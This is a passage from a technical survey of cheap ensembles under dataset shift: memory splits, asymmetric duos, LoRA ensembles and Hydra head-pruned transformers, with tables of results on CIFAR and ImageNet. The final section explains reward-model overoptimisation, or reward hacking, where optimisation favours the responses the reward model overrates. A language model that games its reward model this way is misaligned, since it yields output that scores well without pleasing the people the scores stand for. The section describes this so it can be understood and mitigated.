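5. Compare the candidates by NLL on the shifted set, at each severity if there are several, and check the sign of the confidence gap. Without labelled shifted data, choose individual scaling if a substantial shift is likely and joint scaling if the data will stay close to the training distribution.
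6. Apply the same steps to a single model and, if the budget allows, a small deep ensemble. Otherwise a cheap ensemble may appear better only because it received a better temperature.

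## Choosing what to do with a fixed budget

An efficient ensemble can beat a single model and still be a poor use of resources, because the same parameters, training time or inference time could instead go to several thinner networks that share no parameters, one larger network, or a small second network added to the one already in use.

### Several thinner networks

One network has about as many parameters as four networks of half its width, or sixteen of a quarter of its width. Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov (2020), in *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget*, call dividing the parameters this way a memory split. They held the total parameter count constant, varied the number of networks, and tuned the learning rate and regularisation separately for each width. On CIFAR-100, one 28-layer wide ResNet with 36.8 million parameters reached 80.60% accuracy, while sixteen networks of a quarter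 of its width reached 82.52%.

Splitting the budget also helped VGG networks and a German-to-English translation transformer at all but the smallest budgets. Very thin networks share errors that averaging cannot remove. Extra width hardly improves networks that are already very wide, and with eight times the usual number of parameters, two networks easily beat one. Calibrated NLL improved wherever accuracy did, and was best with the same number of networks as accuracy or slightly more.

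With regularisation turned off, the best splits of the two convolutional networks had more and smaller members, so some of the advantage of splitting comes from averaging away overfitting that better tuning would have prevented. But splitting still performed better after tuning with a grid search, and after a separate search with Bayesian optimisation.

The same team then looked for a way to find a good split without training every candidate. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, consider the probability that a network gives to the true class of one image, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over random starts. The expected NLL of $n$ networks on that image is

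$$\text{NLL}_n=-\log\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2}\cdot\frac1n+O\!\left(\frac{1}{n^2}\right).$$

Suppose networks are equally likely to predict 0.9 or 0.5, so that $\mu=0.7$ and $\sigma^2=0.04$. An infinitely large ensemble has an NLL of 0.357. The second term adds 0.041 for one network, 0.020 for two and 0.010 for four, so each doubling of the ensemble size halves the remaining possible reduction in NLL.

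In experiments on CIFAR, calibrated NLL closely followed a curve of the form $c+bn^a$, with $a$ slightly above −1, for ensembles of every size. This required applying the temperature before averaging, because scaling afterwards sometimes broke the pattern. The curve gives a procedure for choosing a split:

1. Train about six networks at each of several widths.
2. Measure the calibrated NLL of the small ensembles one can build from them, with up to four members.
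3. Fit $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each width and extrapolate to larger ensembles.
4. Among the combinations that use the whole parameter budget, pick the one with the lowest predicted NLL.

In most cases this procedure picked the best split of the budget or a neighbouring one whose NLL was barely worse. It requires a lot of training, with six networks at each width, so it mainly suits models that will be in use for a long time. The networks trained at the chosen width can be reused as ensemble members.

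*When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) measures the budget in arithmetic operations instead of parameters. On CIFAR-10, eight thin 16-layer networks reached 95% accuracy with 80 million operations per image, while one network four times as wide needed 150 million. On ImageNet, the paper tested EfficientNets, a family of networks numbered by size. Two B3 networks were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer operations, but ensembles of the small B0 were less accurate than a single B1 for the same amount of computation. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) likewise found that ensembles are more efficient than the largest EfficientNets and ResNets, but that single models are more efficient when compute is scarce.

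These results are for unshifted test data. The main evidence under shift comes from the half-width ensemble of Havasi and colleagues. It did about as well as the deep ensemble on corrupted CIFAR images, but it has no ImageNet results.

A theorem seems to contradict the memory split. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, study models that compute fixed random features of the input and train only a linear layer on top, with a penalty on large weights. The error of $K$ averaged models is

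$$E_K=\text{bias}^2+\frac{\text{variance}}{K}.$$

Ruben and colleagues prove that if one divides a fixed number of features among $K$ models and chooses the best penalty for each $K$, the error rises with $K$, so a single large model is always best. Dividing the features shrinks each model, which raises the error more than averaging lowers it.

Splitting the budget does little harm as long as each member has many more features than there are training examples. Ensembles also stay close to their best score over a wider range of penalties, so poor tuning hurts them less. The theorem does not cover ordinary neural networks, which learn their features, so it does not contradict the results on CIFAR. It is still a good reason to tune the single network's weight decay before concluding that splitting helps.

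### One larger network

Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble offers any benefit under shift that a better single network would not. They collected 137 CIFAR-10 models and 78 ImageNet models, and formed four-network deep ensembles from ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures. The shifted test sets were corrupted images, newly collected versions of the original test sets, and CINIC-10, which has the CIFAR-10 classes but takes its images from ImageNet.

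Among single networks, accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy on a shifted one very well, with the points close to a straight line. A model is effectively robust if it does better on shifted data than this line predicts. The deep ensembles were more accurate than their members on both kinds of data, but they were not effectively robust, because they lay on the same line as the single models. The coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. NLL and the Brier score gave the same result, though the relation for NLL was less straight. ECE on clean data hardly predicts ECE on shifted data, so Abe and colleagues used a squared calibration error instead, and again found no advantage for ensembles. Dropout, BatchEnsemble and MIMO were not effectively robust either.

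A second experiment compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one much wider 18-layer network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newly collected test set. They also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one, about as high as the correlation between two matched ensembles.

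The third piece of evidence concerns disagreement. Abe and colleagues measure a prediction's uncertainty as $U(p)=1-\sum_y p(y)^2$, which splits exactly into two parts:

$$U(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}U(p_m)+\text{variance between members}.$$

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the difference, 0.08, is the variance between the members. This variance was larger on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared images on which the members were equally uncertain individually, the variance was nearly the same on familiar and shifted data. Members disagree more under shift mainly because each is less certain, which a single network can also capture.

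*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives this some theoretical support by bounding the difference between an ensemble of $M$ random-feature models and one model with $M$ times as many features.

The argument holds only for a single network that already matches the ensemble on clean data, on the metric that matters. A larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy and still fail to replace it. On clean ImageNet, the double-width ResNet-50 of Havasi and colleagues was slightly more accurate than their deep ensemble (77.9% against 77.5%) but had a worse NLL (0.938 against 0.877). On ImageNet-C, it was again more accurate but had a worse NLL and ECE. This fits the finding of Abe and colleagues, since the wider network's NLL was already worse on clean data.

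Laurent and colleagues report a similar case on ImageNet-R, a dataset of artistic renditions. Their single large ResNet-50, with almost four times as many parameters as an ensemble of four ordinary ResNet-50s, was more accurate than the ensemble but had clearly worse NLL and ECE. Temperature scaling might narrow the gap in NLL and ECE, since the ensemble was underconfident on clean images.

There may also be no single network that matches the ensemble. Doubling the width was not enough in the CIFAR-10 test by Ovadia and colleagues, and the largest model in a family has no larger version to train. Abe and colleagues accept that such a network is not always easy to train, and they regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model without understanding it. Their result leaves resource use as the main reason to choose one over the other, but their experiments matched models by score, so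 they do not show which option uses fewer resources.

### A large network with a small one

The smallest deep ensemble doubles the cost of prediction. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, instead pair a large network with a much smaller one, the sidekick, and add their logits with different weights:

$$z_{\text{duo}}(x)=w_L\,z_L(x)+w_S\,z_S(x).$$

The two weights are chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data, which takes seconds once both networks' outputs are on disk. The weights need not add up to 1, so fitting them also calibrates the pair. If the sidekick doesn't help, its weight can fall to zero, leaving only the large network's output.

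Suppose there are two classes. The large network's logit is 2 higher for the first class, giving that class a probability of 0.88, while the sidekick's is 1 higher for the second. Weighting the networks' logits by 0.8 and 0.2 leaves the first class ahead by 1.4, with a probability of 0.80. Equal weights would reduce that probability to 0.62 and give the weaker network too much influence.

The relative increase in arithmetic is the sidekick's operation count divided by the large network's. For example, pairing a ConvNeXt-Base (89 million parameters, 15 billion operations per image) with a sidekick (9 million parameters, 1.6 billion operations) takes about 11% more operations than running the ConvNeXt-Base alone. Operation counts tracked measured speed fairly well on one graphics card.

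Zhou and colleagues paired four large pretrained networks with many smaller "sidekick" networks. Two of their five test sets, ImageNetV2 and iWildCam photographs from new camera locations, contain natural shifts. They used only unshifted data to fit the weights for combining each pair's outputs. When the sidekick added at least about 10% to the computation, the pairs consistently improved accuracy, or macro F1 on iWildCam, over the large network alone. Smaller sidekicks gave no such improvement and occasionally did slight harm. When the two outputs were weighted equally, pairs of very unequal size could do much worse than the large network alone.

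Duos, which pair a large network with a smaller "sidekick", improved the ranking of predictions by uncertainty more reliably than they improved accuracy. Even with very small sidekicks, they separated right answers from wrong ones better than the large network alone. They could also classify a larger share of images at 98% accuracy while passing the rest to a person. Most of these gains remained when the sidekick changed only the confidence and the large network still chose the class.

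The duo's ECE was barely better than that of the large network with temperature scaling, so a duo is more useful for deciding which cases to send to a person than for correcting predicted probabilities. The experiments covered only image classification, included no corrupted benchmark, and mainly compared duos with single large networks, so it is unknown how duos rank against efficient ensembles.

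### One budget worked through

Suppose a CIFAR-100 classifier may have at most 37 million parameters and take at most 1 millisecond per image. A 28-layer wide ResNet of standard width just fits. The prediction times and corrupted-image scores in the table come from Havasi and colleagues, who measured them on one TPU core. Most parameter counts come from Laurent and colleagues. The thin ensemble's size and the duo's figures are estimates based on width.

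| Option | Parameters, millions | Arithmetic, single model = 1 | Time per image, ms | NLL on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 36.5 | 1 | 0.632 | 2.700 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 36.7 | 4 | 2.552 | 2.490 |
| MIMO, 3 members | 36.5 | 1 | 0.639 | 2.284 |
| Packed-Ensembles, 4 members | 36.6 | 1 | – | – |
| Thin ensemble, 4 half-width networks | about 36.5 | about 1 | 0.823 | 2.190 |
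| Duo, 95% and 30% of standard width | about 36.5 | about 1 | – | – |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 146 | 4 | 2.536 | 2.270 |

The deep ensemble exceeds both limits, and BatchEnsemble exceeds the time limit. Of the options with complete figures, the thin ensemble has the best NLL and takes 30% longer than the single model. If its members train for 200 epochs each, training all four takes about as much arithmetic as one ordinary run, while training MIMO takes about five times as much.

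The packed ensemble has the same half-width members in one network, so its NLL should be similar, but it may be too slow. If it slowed down as much as the packed ResNet-50 that Laurent and colleagues timed, it would take 1.05 to 1.6 milliseconds, just over the limit.

The duo has to fit into the same 37 million parameters, so its large network must be about 5% narrower. Zhou and colleagues tested only pretrained networks, so their results don't show how a duo would do when trained from scratch on CIFAR.

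The best choice depends on the time and storage limits. With a limit of 0.7 milliseconds, only MIMO and the single model fit. At 3 milliseconds, BatchEnsemble fits too, but the thin ensemble still has a better NLL and takes a third of the time. If the storage limit also rose to 150 million parameters, the deep ensemble would fit. It was only 0.4 points more accurate than the thin ensemble on these corrupted images, and its unscaled NLL was worse.

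### Choosing by the binding constraint

Start with a well-tuned single model and a fitted temperature, whatever the constraint. No ensemble is certain to beat it, as recent time-series results from Lafage and colleagues show:

| Accuracy, % (Lafage and colleagues) | Single model | BatchEnsemble | Packed-Ensembles | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 76.3 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Beef | 75.0 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 66.7 |

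If training compute is the limit and a good network already exists, good options are adding a sidekick or collecting extra members with fast geometric ensembling or SWAG. The evidence under natural shift is stronger for the sidekick, but only for pretrained image classifiers. When training from scratch, a good option is a thin ensemble with the total size of one network, which works best when the base network is wide. Snapshots suit networks that cannot be made narrower. They did well for their training compute on clean CIFAR images, but there is little evidence on corrupted ones.

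If storage is the limit, a thin or packed ensemble is again the first choice for images, though its results are strong on corrupted CIFAR and weaker on ImageNet. For tabular data and short time series, BatchEnsemble with random signs is a better choice. It matched or beat deep ensembles on several such datasets, though mostly with very small networks. Its weak NLL on corrupted images makes it hard to recommend for image classifiers unless it performs well in a test on the user's own data.

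If latency is the limit and several processors are available, independent members can run in parallel. On a single processor with almost no time to spare, MIMO is the only option here that adds almost no delay. However, most of the evidence for it comes from its inventors, and it needs long training and a network with spare capacity. If a delay of 10% to 20% is acceptable and pretrained networks are available, a duo is easier to build and much harder to get wrong.

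When there is enough compute for two or three times what one network needs, it makes sense to compare a small deep ensemble with the next larger single model and pick the one with the lower NLL after temperature scaling both. If there are no shifted data to test on, the ensemble is the safer choice, because the larger network must first match its NLL on clean data and often does not. This assumes the ensemble members start from different random weights. Networks fine-tuned from one pretrained model tend to end up in the same loss basin, so adding a second or third helps much less.

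## Cheap ensembles of pretrained transformers and language models

Few people now train a large network from random weights. Instead, they take a checkpoint, the saved weights of a network already trained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning needs far less compute than pretraining, but it removes the main source of variety in a deep ensemble, because every member starts from the same weights. The members then differ only in the new output layer, the order of the examples and similar random details.

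### One checkpoint or several

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, measured how much accuracy an ensemble loses when its members start from the same pretrained checkpoint. Using ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet, they compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint with ensembles of five fine-tuned from separately pretrained checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, after pretraining without labels, a single fine-tuned network reached 85.96% accuracy, the ensemble from one checkpoint 87.33%, and the ensemble from five checkpoints 88.10%. The shared checkpoint therefore kept 64% of the gain over a single network. The gap between the two ensembles was only 0.17 points on CIFAR-10, but 1.3 to 2.4 points on the scene dataset SUN-397.

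Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint ended in the same basin, with no marked drop in accuracy along the line between them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues asked whether snapshot cycles, which repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, could find more varied members inside or outside that basin. They fine-tuned the first network normally, then varied the length and peak learning rate of the later cycles. They also tried StarSSE, a version in which every later member starts from the first fine-tuned network instead of the previous snapshot.

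| CIFAR-100, five members (Sadrtdinov and colleagues) | Average member, % | Disagreement relative to error, % | Ensemble, % | Average member on CIFAR-100-C, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning, one checkpoint | 85.96 | 66 | 87.33 | 58.53 |
| Separate fine-tuning, five checkpoints | 85.96 | 80 | 88.10 | 58.53 |
| Snapshots, gentle cycles | 85.87 | 47 | 86.57 | 57.83 |
| Snapshots, best cycles | 85.27 | 72 | 87.11 | 57.56 |
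| Snapshots, strong cycles | 82.52 | 81 | 85.60 | 54.20 |
| StarSSE, best cycles | 85.79 | 72 | 87.63 | 57.91 |

Gentle cycles produced nearly identical members. Strong cycles left the basin and produced members as different as separately pretrained networks, but their ensemble did worse than one fine-tuned network. Test accuracy fell from cycle to cycle while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum, so the members were overfitting the new task and losing what they had gained from pretraining. Penalizing distance from the first fine-tuned network raised the strong-cycle ensemble's accuracy to 87.26%, which supports this explanation, although the team chose the penalty's strength using the test set.

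Snapshot ensembles worked best when their training cycles stayed inside the basin. StarSSE did better than ordinary snapshots because its members don't drift further away with each cycle, but it still closed only 39% of the gap between one checkpoint and five. Its results also varied by task. With supervised pretraining, it closed 81% of the gap on SUN-397, while on CIFAR-10 it was slightly less accurate than separate fine-tuning.

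The ranking changed on corrupted images. Adding members to the gentle-cycle ensemble hardly raised its accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, and both tuned snapshot methods fell behind separate fine-tuning from one checkpoint. StarSSE's members still disagreed more than separately fine-tuned networks did, so lack of variety was not the cause. But they were individually less accurate, by 0.6 points on corrupted images compared with 0.2 on clean ones. Someone who tuned the cycles on clean validation images would therefore have picked the method that did worse under shift. The study measured only accuracy, so the predicted probabilities may have followed a different pattern.

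One advantage of members that share a basin is that averaging their weights can produce a good single network, called a model soup. On clean CIFAR-100 images, a soup of StarSSE members was as accurate as the ensemble of the same members. On CIFAR-100-C, it was more accurate than that ensemble and considerably more accurate than the ensemble of separately fine-tuned networks from one checkpoint. A soup needs one forward pass instead of five, but it provides no measure of disagreement between members. Starting from the same checkpoint is also not enough for a soup to work, since averaging the weights of the separately fine-tuned networks gave no improvement over a single one of them.

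The sidekick networks of Zhou and colleagues avoid the shared start in another way, because each has its own architecture and pretraining. This may partly explain why such a small network adds useful information to a large one. The gains from adding a sidekick also held when the large network was a model soup.

In the WILDS experiments of Seligmann and colleagues, ensembles whose members shared a pretrained checkpoint still helped on image tasks, but hardly at all on text. It is worth fine-tuning a second member and measuring the gain before training more.

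### LoRA ensembles

Even when separately fine-tuned members are useful, each is a full copy of the network, which is a serious problem for a model with billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces this cost by freezing the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and training only a small addition to it. In a LoRA ensemble, member $i$ has its own addition:

$$W_i=W_0+B_iA_i.$$

If $W_0$ has $k$ rows and $d$ columns, $B_i$ is a $k\times r$ matrix and $A_i$ an $r\times d$ matrix, with small rank $r$. For a 768×768 matrix and $r=8$, each member adds 12,288 parameters, or 2.1% of the original matrix. A BatchEnsemble member would add 1,536.

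BatchEnsemble multiplies the shared weights, whereas LoRA adds to them, so the two methods can reach different matrices. BatchEnsemble also usually trains the shared weights. Its scaling leaves any zero entry in the shared matrix at zero, so a member cannot add a connection between an input and an output that the shared matrix lacks, but a rank-one LoRA update can. BatchEnsemble can flip the sign of every row with a single vector, which a low-rank addition usually cannot do.

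Pretraining also makes BatchEnsemble hard to initialise. The random signs that worked best for networks trained from scratch would flip the signs of half of each member's weights on average, disrupting the pretrained features. Scaling vectors close to 1 preserve those features, but the members then start out nearly identical.

#### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on language models has moved partly from separate LoRA members to single adapters with varied predictions. A LoRA update is a sum of $r$ rank-one parts. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) randomly switch off some of these parts, as dropout does with hidden units, and use the variation to calibrate the prediction. They report very good calibration with no loss of reasoning accuracy. *Soft Specialists* (2026) keeps several LoRA members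 on one frozen language model but lets them interact during training. Because joint training failed for ordinary ensembles, the accuracy of the individual members is worth checking as well as the variety among them.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fits a probability distribution over a LoRA update during training, rather than building an ensemble of separate members. The experiment trained models on elementary science questions and tested them under a small shift, to other school science questions, and a large shift, to university and professional questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. The main competitor was a Laplace approximation, which adds uncertainty to an ordinary LoRA after training. It had lower ECE on familiar questions and under the small shift. Under the large shift, *Bayesian-LoRA* had the best ECE in three of the four subjects, but in engineering its ECE was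 20.4%, compared with 12.8% for the Laplace method. Temperature scaling fitted on clean data shows a similar pattern.

Gabetni, Curci and colleagues (2025) report the least favourable evidence on LoRA ensembles for vision transformers in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers*, where they used them as a baseline. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three rank-4 LoRA members reached 80.68% accuracy and a single network reached 80.67%, both with an NLL of 0.71. The two were also almost identical on CIFAR-100. BatchEnsemble, which the team added to a pretrained network, stayed within 0.15 points of the single network on both datasets.

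#### The earlier, more favourable results

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains. It compares ensembles of 16 vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and on HAM10000, a set of photographs of skin lesions. All the members, including the fully fine-tuned ones, started from the same pretrained network.

| Accuracy, % / NLL / ECE (Mühlematter and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions |
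|---|---|---|
| One network, full fine-tuning | 76.6 / 1.181 / 0.145 | 84.1 / 1.138 / 0.139 |
| One network, LoRA | 79.6 / 0.671 / 0.014 | 83.2 / 0.569 / 0.085 |
| BatchEnsemble | 68.8 / 1.093 / 0.102 | 76.8 / 0.651 / 0.064 |
| Ensemble, full fine-tuning | 79.8 / 0.745 / 0.100 | 85.8 / 0.536 / 0.105 |
| LoRA ensemble | 82.5 / 0.587 / 0.035 | 88.0 / 0.342 / 0.037 |

The LoRA ensemble beat the fully fine-tuned ensemble on every measure, but much of its advantage came from LoRA itself, not from averaging. Switching from one fully fine-tuned network to one LoRA network accounts for 86% of the total drop in NLL on CIFAR-100 and 71% on the skin lesions. Training fewer weights seems to have prevented overconfidence. On CIFAR-100, averaging the LoRA members made ECE worse because they were already slightly underconfident, and temperature scaling corrected this.

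The quality of the single network probably explains most of the disagreement with Gabetni and colleagues. Their fully fine-tuned transformer had 92.15% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and an ECE of 0.007, so there was little overconfidence for LoRA to prevent. Their checkpoint was pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and their transformer used smaller image patches. They also averaged three members instead of 16, which limited how much an ensemble could help.

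Some of the gain in the 2024 study comes from averaging. The ensemble was 2.9 points more accurate than one LoRA network on CIFAR-100 and 4.8 points more accurate on the skin lesions. On the skin lesions, the LoRA members' predictions differed more than those of the fully fine-tuned members, whose weights had stayed close to the checkpoint and to one another. But the team split the skin photographs at random without keeping pictures of the same lesion or patient together, so the test images may have been unusually similar to the training images.

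BatchEnsemble was the weakest ensemble in both columns, and on CIFAR-100 it was almost 8 points less accurate than a single ordinary network. Gabetni and colleagues got a near-neutral result, which suggests that the implementation matters a great deal, but neither study gives a reason to prefer BatchEnsemble for a pretrained transformer.

The paper's snapshot baseline is unusable as evidence because its CIFAR-100 accuracy of 77.0% and Brier score of 1.614 cannot both be correct. A correct prediction scores less than 1 and a wrong one at most 2, so the average at that accuracy could not exceed 1.23.

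Mühlematter and colleagues report that the LoRA ensemble also kept its lead in accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C as the corruption grew stronger. However, full fine-tuning gave slightly more accurate ensembles than LoRA on recordings of everyday sounds, sentences from film reviews and a large collection of species photographs.

The method mainly saves memory. With 16 members, the LoRA ensemble had about one-fourteenth as many parameters as the fully fine-tuned ensemble and used a ninth of the memory at prediction. It was also more than five times as fast when processing one image at a time, but training took about as long, and every member still needs its own forward pass. The team advises keeping the rank low unless accuracy suffers, because a high rank can worsen calibration.

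*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) found that LoRA ensembles of models with up to 13 billion parameters were more accurate and better calibrated than a single LoRA on multiple-choice questions. They also did better than ensembles made with dropout or by training only the last layer. Strong weight decay usually improved the ensemble further. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses a related form of regularisation, which treats the pretrained model as a prior and penalises members for moving away from it. This penalty makes members more alike, but the snapshot results of Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest that staying near the checkpoint often helps more than the lost diversity hurts.

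### Hydra Ensembles: removing different attention heads

If members that start from one checkpoint are too similar, one can make them structurally different. A transformer layer has two parts. In the first, several attention heads each combine information from different positions of the input. In the second, a small fully connected network, the MLP, processes each position separately. Gabetni and colleagues build a Hydra Ensemble by removing different heads from copies of one pretrained transformer:

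1. Make three copies of the network and choose which heads to remove from each. On ImageNet, an average of eight of the 12 heads in each layer remain.
2. Fine-tune each copy separately.
3. Place the remaining heads of all three copies side by side in one network, using grouped layers that keep them separate.
4. Average the MLP weights of the three copies, so that all members share one MLP per layer.
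5. Run the combined network once and average the three predictions.

There are two ways to choose which heads to remove. The Taylor version multiplies each weight by its gradient to estimate how much the loss depends on it, and removes the heads with the lowest scores. The circuit version switches off one head at a time, scores the network on validation data, and permanently removes the head whose absence gives the best score. This score can include how well the network separates familiar images from images of unknown classes, which requires a validation set that includes unknown classes.

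Nearly all the variety among ensemble members comes from using different heads. In a test that varied one source of randomness at a time, members with different heads disagreed on 11% of clean ImageNet images, close to the 13% for a deep ensemble. Members with the same heads but different batch orders disagreed on 2%. On images of unknown classes, the entropy difference between members with different heads was 0.12, about half the deep ensemble's 0.23.

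Averaging the MLPs lowered accuracy only slightly, from 81.00% with separate MLPs to 80.88%. This probably works for the same reason that model soups do, since the three copies started from one checkpoint and their weights remain compatible.

#### Results on ImageNet-C

Gabetni and colleagues tested the ensembles on ImageNet-C with three members each. Each member of the deep ensemble was pretrained and fine-tuned separately, which makes it a baseline that is hard to match and takes a great deal of compute to train. Packed-Ensembles and MIMO were also fully pretrained. The table includes single pruned networks to show what pruning and fine-tuning achieve without an ensemble.

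| ImageNet-C (Gabetni and colleagues) | Accuracy, severity 1, % | Severity 3 | Severity 5 | Average over severities 1–5 | Brier score, average | Share of accuracy gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 70.44 | 56.57 | 31.97 | 53.47 | 0.58 | – |
| Packed-Ensembles | 68.11 | 52.87 | 28.81 | 50.23 | 0.61 | −89% |
| MIMO | 71.49 | 58.78 | 34.40 | 55.42 | 0.56 | 53% |
| BatchEnsemble | 70.10 | 56.21 | 31.72 | 53.13 | 0.58 | −9% |
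| LoRA ensemble | 70.27 | 56.34 | 31.79 | 53.27 | 0.58 | −5% |
| Dropout | 70.44 | 57.39 | 33.22 | 54.21 | 0.57 | 20% |
| One pruned network, Taylor | 70.63 | 57.84 | 34.92 | 55.00 | 0.58 | 42% |
| One pruned network, circuit | 70.00 | 56.52 | 32.66 | 53.59 | 0.59 | 3% |
| Hydra, Taylor | 71.65 | 59.35 | 36.79 | 56.50 | 0.56 | 83% |
| Hydra, circuit | 70.81 | 57.62 | 33.73 | 54.59 | 0.59 | 31% |
| Deep ensemble | 73.11 | 60.43 | 35.97 | 57.12 | 0.55 | 100% |

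The Taylor version of Hydra comes closest to the deep ensemble and is more accurate at severity 5. But on ImageNet, its pruned members trained for up to 120,000 steps with label smoothing, dropout and random image changes such as altered contrast and brightness, while the baselines, a single model and the deep ensemble, trained for up to 20,000 steps with only cropping and flipping. ImageNet-C also includes contrast and brightness corruptions, so the training recipe itself may have helped.

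One pruned network trained this way kept 42% of the gain, more than a LoRA ensemble or dropout did. Averaging three of them added another 1.5 points of accuracy, which is a fairer estimate of what the ensemble contributes. The comparison lacks an unpruned network trained with the longer recipe, which would show how much of the rest of the gain comes from training.

Despite their good accuracy on corrupted images, the Taylor and circuit versions had worse NLLs on clean ImageNet images (0.75 and 0.74) than the single model (0.71) and the deep ensemble (0.65). Label smoothing may have caused some of this difference. Gabetni and colleagues report Brier scores but no NLL for ImageNet-C, so their ImageNet-C results can't be compared directly with the NLL shares for convolutional networks.

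The circuit version was less accurate than the Taylor version on corrupted images, but on average it separated known from unknown classes slightly better than the deep ensemble did. The choice of heads should therefore depend on whether a user expects corrupted images of known classes or clear images of unknown ones.

Among the baselines, MIMO kept 53% of the deep ensemble's accuracy gain on corrupted images but was no more accurate than the single model on clean ones. MIMO's inventors did not run this test, so it is useful support for their results on convolutional networks. Packed-Ensembles did worse than the single model at every corruption severity. The scores on clean images match those Lafage and colleagues reported for the same architecture, so the two papers probably describe the same networks and should not count as independent evidence against packing.

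#### What Hydra saves

If the hidden size is $d$, the attention part of a standard layer has $4d^2$ weights and the MLP has $8d^2$. With $M$ members that each keep a fraction $h$ of the heads, a Hydra layer has

$$4Mh\,d^2+8d^2$$

weights. For three members and $h=2/3$, that is $16d^2$, compared with $12d^2$ for one network and $36d^2$ for a deep ensemble. The measured totals are 116, 87 and 260 million parameters.

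Hydra saves much less arithmetic. Each member's activations still pass separately through the shared MLP, so Hydra needs 46 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 53 billion for the deep ensemble and 18 billion for a single network. But in 16-bit arithmetic, Hydra processed the test set in 24.6 seconds, compared with 23.1 for the single network and 69.1 for the deep ensemble.

That speed may come partly from differences in software. One pruned network took 13.2 seconds, 43% less than the unpruned one, with only 12% less arithmetic. In full precision, run times are much closer to proportional to the amount of arithmetic, at 31 seconds for the single model, 82 for Hydra and 94 for the deep ensemble. The pruned networks may have used a faster attention routine in 16-bit mode. If so, a deep ensemble using the same routine would also run faster.

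Hydra can also work without fine-tuning. Gabetni and colleagues removed heads from CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to short text descriptions, and averaged the results over nine datasets. Hydra lowered NLL from 0.98 to 0.93, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.90 with almost no extra computation. Hydra's ECE was 3.5%, compared with 4.0% for temperature scaling.

#### Can pruning do more harm on noisy data?

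Gabetni and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for choosing heads carefully. Let $L_t$ be the loss on clean test data, $L_n$ the loss on noisy data and $\delta$ the change that pruning makes to the weights $\theta$. The gap between the two losses then changes by approximately

$$g_n^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(H_n-H_t)\,\delta.$$

Here $g_n$ is the gradient of the noisy loss. $H_n$ and $H_t$ are the Hessians, matrices of second derivatives that describe how sharply each loss curves. If both terms are at least zero, pruning raises the noisy loss by at least as much as the clean loss.

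The result depends on four assumptions. The network must be at a minimum of the clean test loss, so that the clean gradient is zero. The change $\delta$ must be small enough for the approximation to hold, and it must not point in a direction that lowers the noisy loss. The noisy loss must also curve more sharply than the clean loss in every direction.

The team checked the last two on corrupted CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images. The first term was positive, at 1.19 and 0.37. For the curvature, they compared only the diagonals of the two Hessians, and the average difference was positive on both datasets. This doesn't show that the second term is positive, because $\delta^\top M\delta$ can be negative even when the matrix $M$ has a positive diagonal. For example, if $M$ has rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$, it equals $-2$ for $\delta=(1,-1)$. Computing the second term for the actual $\delta$ would be a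 more direct check, since the argument depends only on that direction.

The small-change assumption is the most doubtful. Before fine-tuning, removing a third of the heads with the Taylor method cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.67% to 66.46%. The proposition also does not cover networks that train further after pruning, as the supervised Hydra members do. After fine-tuning, the Taylor-pruned network was more accurate on ImageNet-C than the unpruned one, though its stronger recipe helped. The argument is therefore a reason to test pruned networks on noisy data, especially networks that have not been fine-tuned, but it does not prove that they will do badly on such data.

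### Reward models, where optimisation shifts the data

A reward model is usually a pretrained language model fine-tuned to predict which of two responses people prefer. Developers use its scores to train another language model, or generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one. Both procedures create dataset shift because they favour high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. Researchers call the resulting failure overoptimisation or reward hacking.

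Suppose member $m$ of a reward ensemble gives response $x$ the score

$$s_m(x)=q(x)+e(x)+\varepsilon_m(x),$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $e$ an error common to all members and $\varepsilon_m$ an error of that member alone. If the individual errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $M$ members reduces that variance to $\sigma^2/M$ but leaves $e$ unchanged. If every member adds 2 points to long answers, the ensemble adds 2 points as well. Using the lowest score instead of the average, a common precaution, does not remove the common error either.

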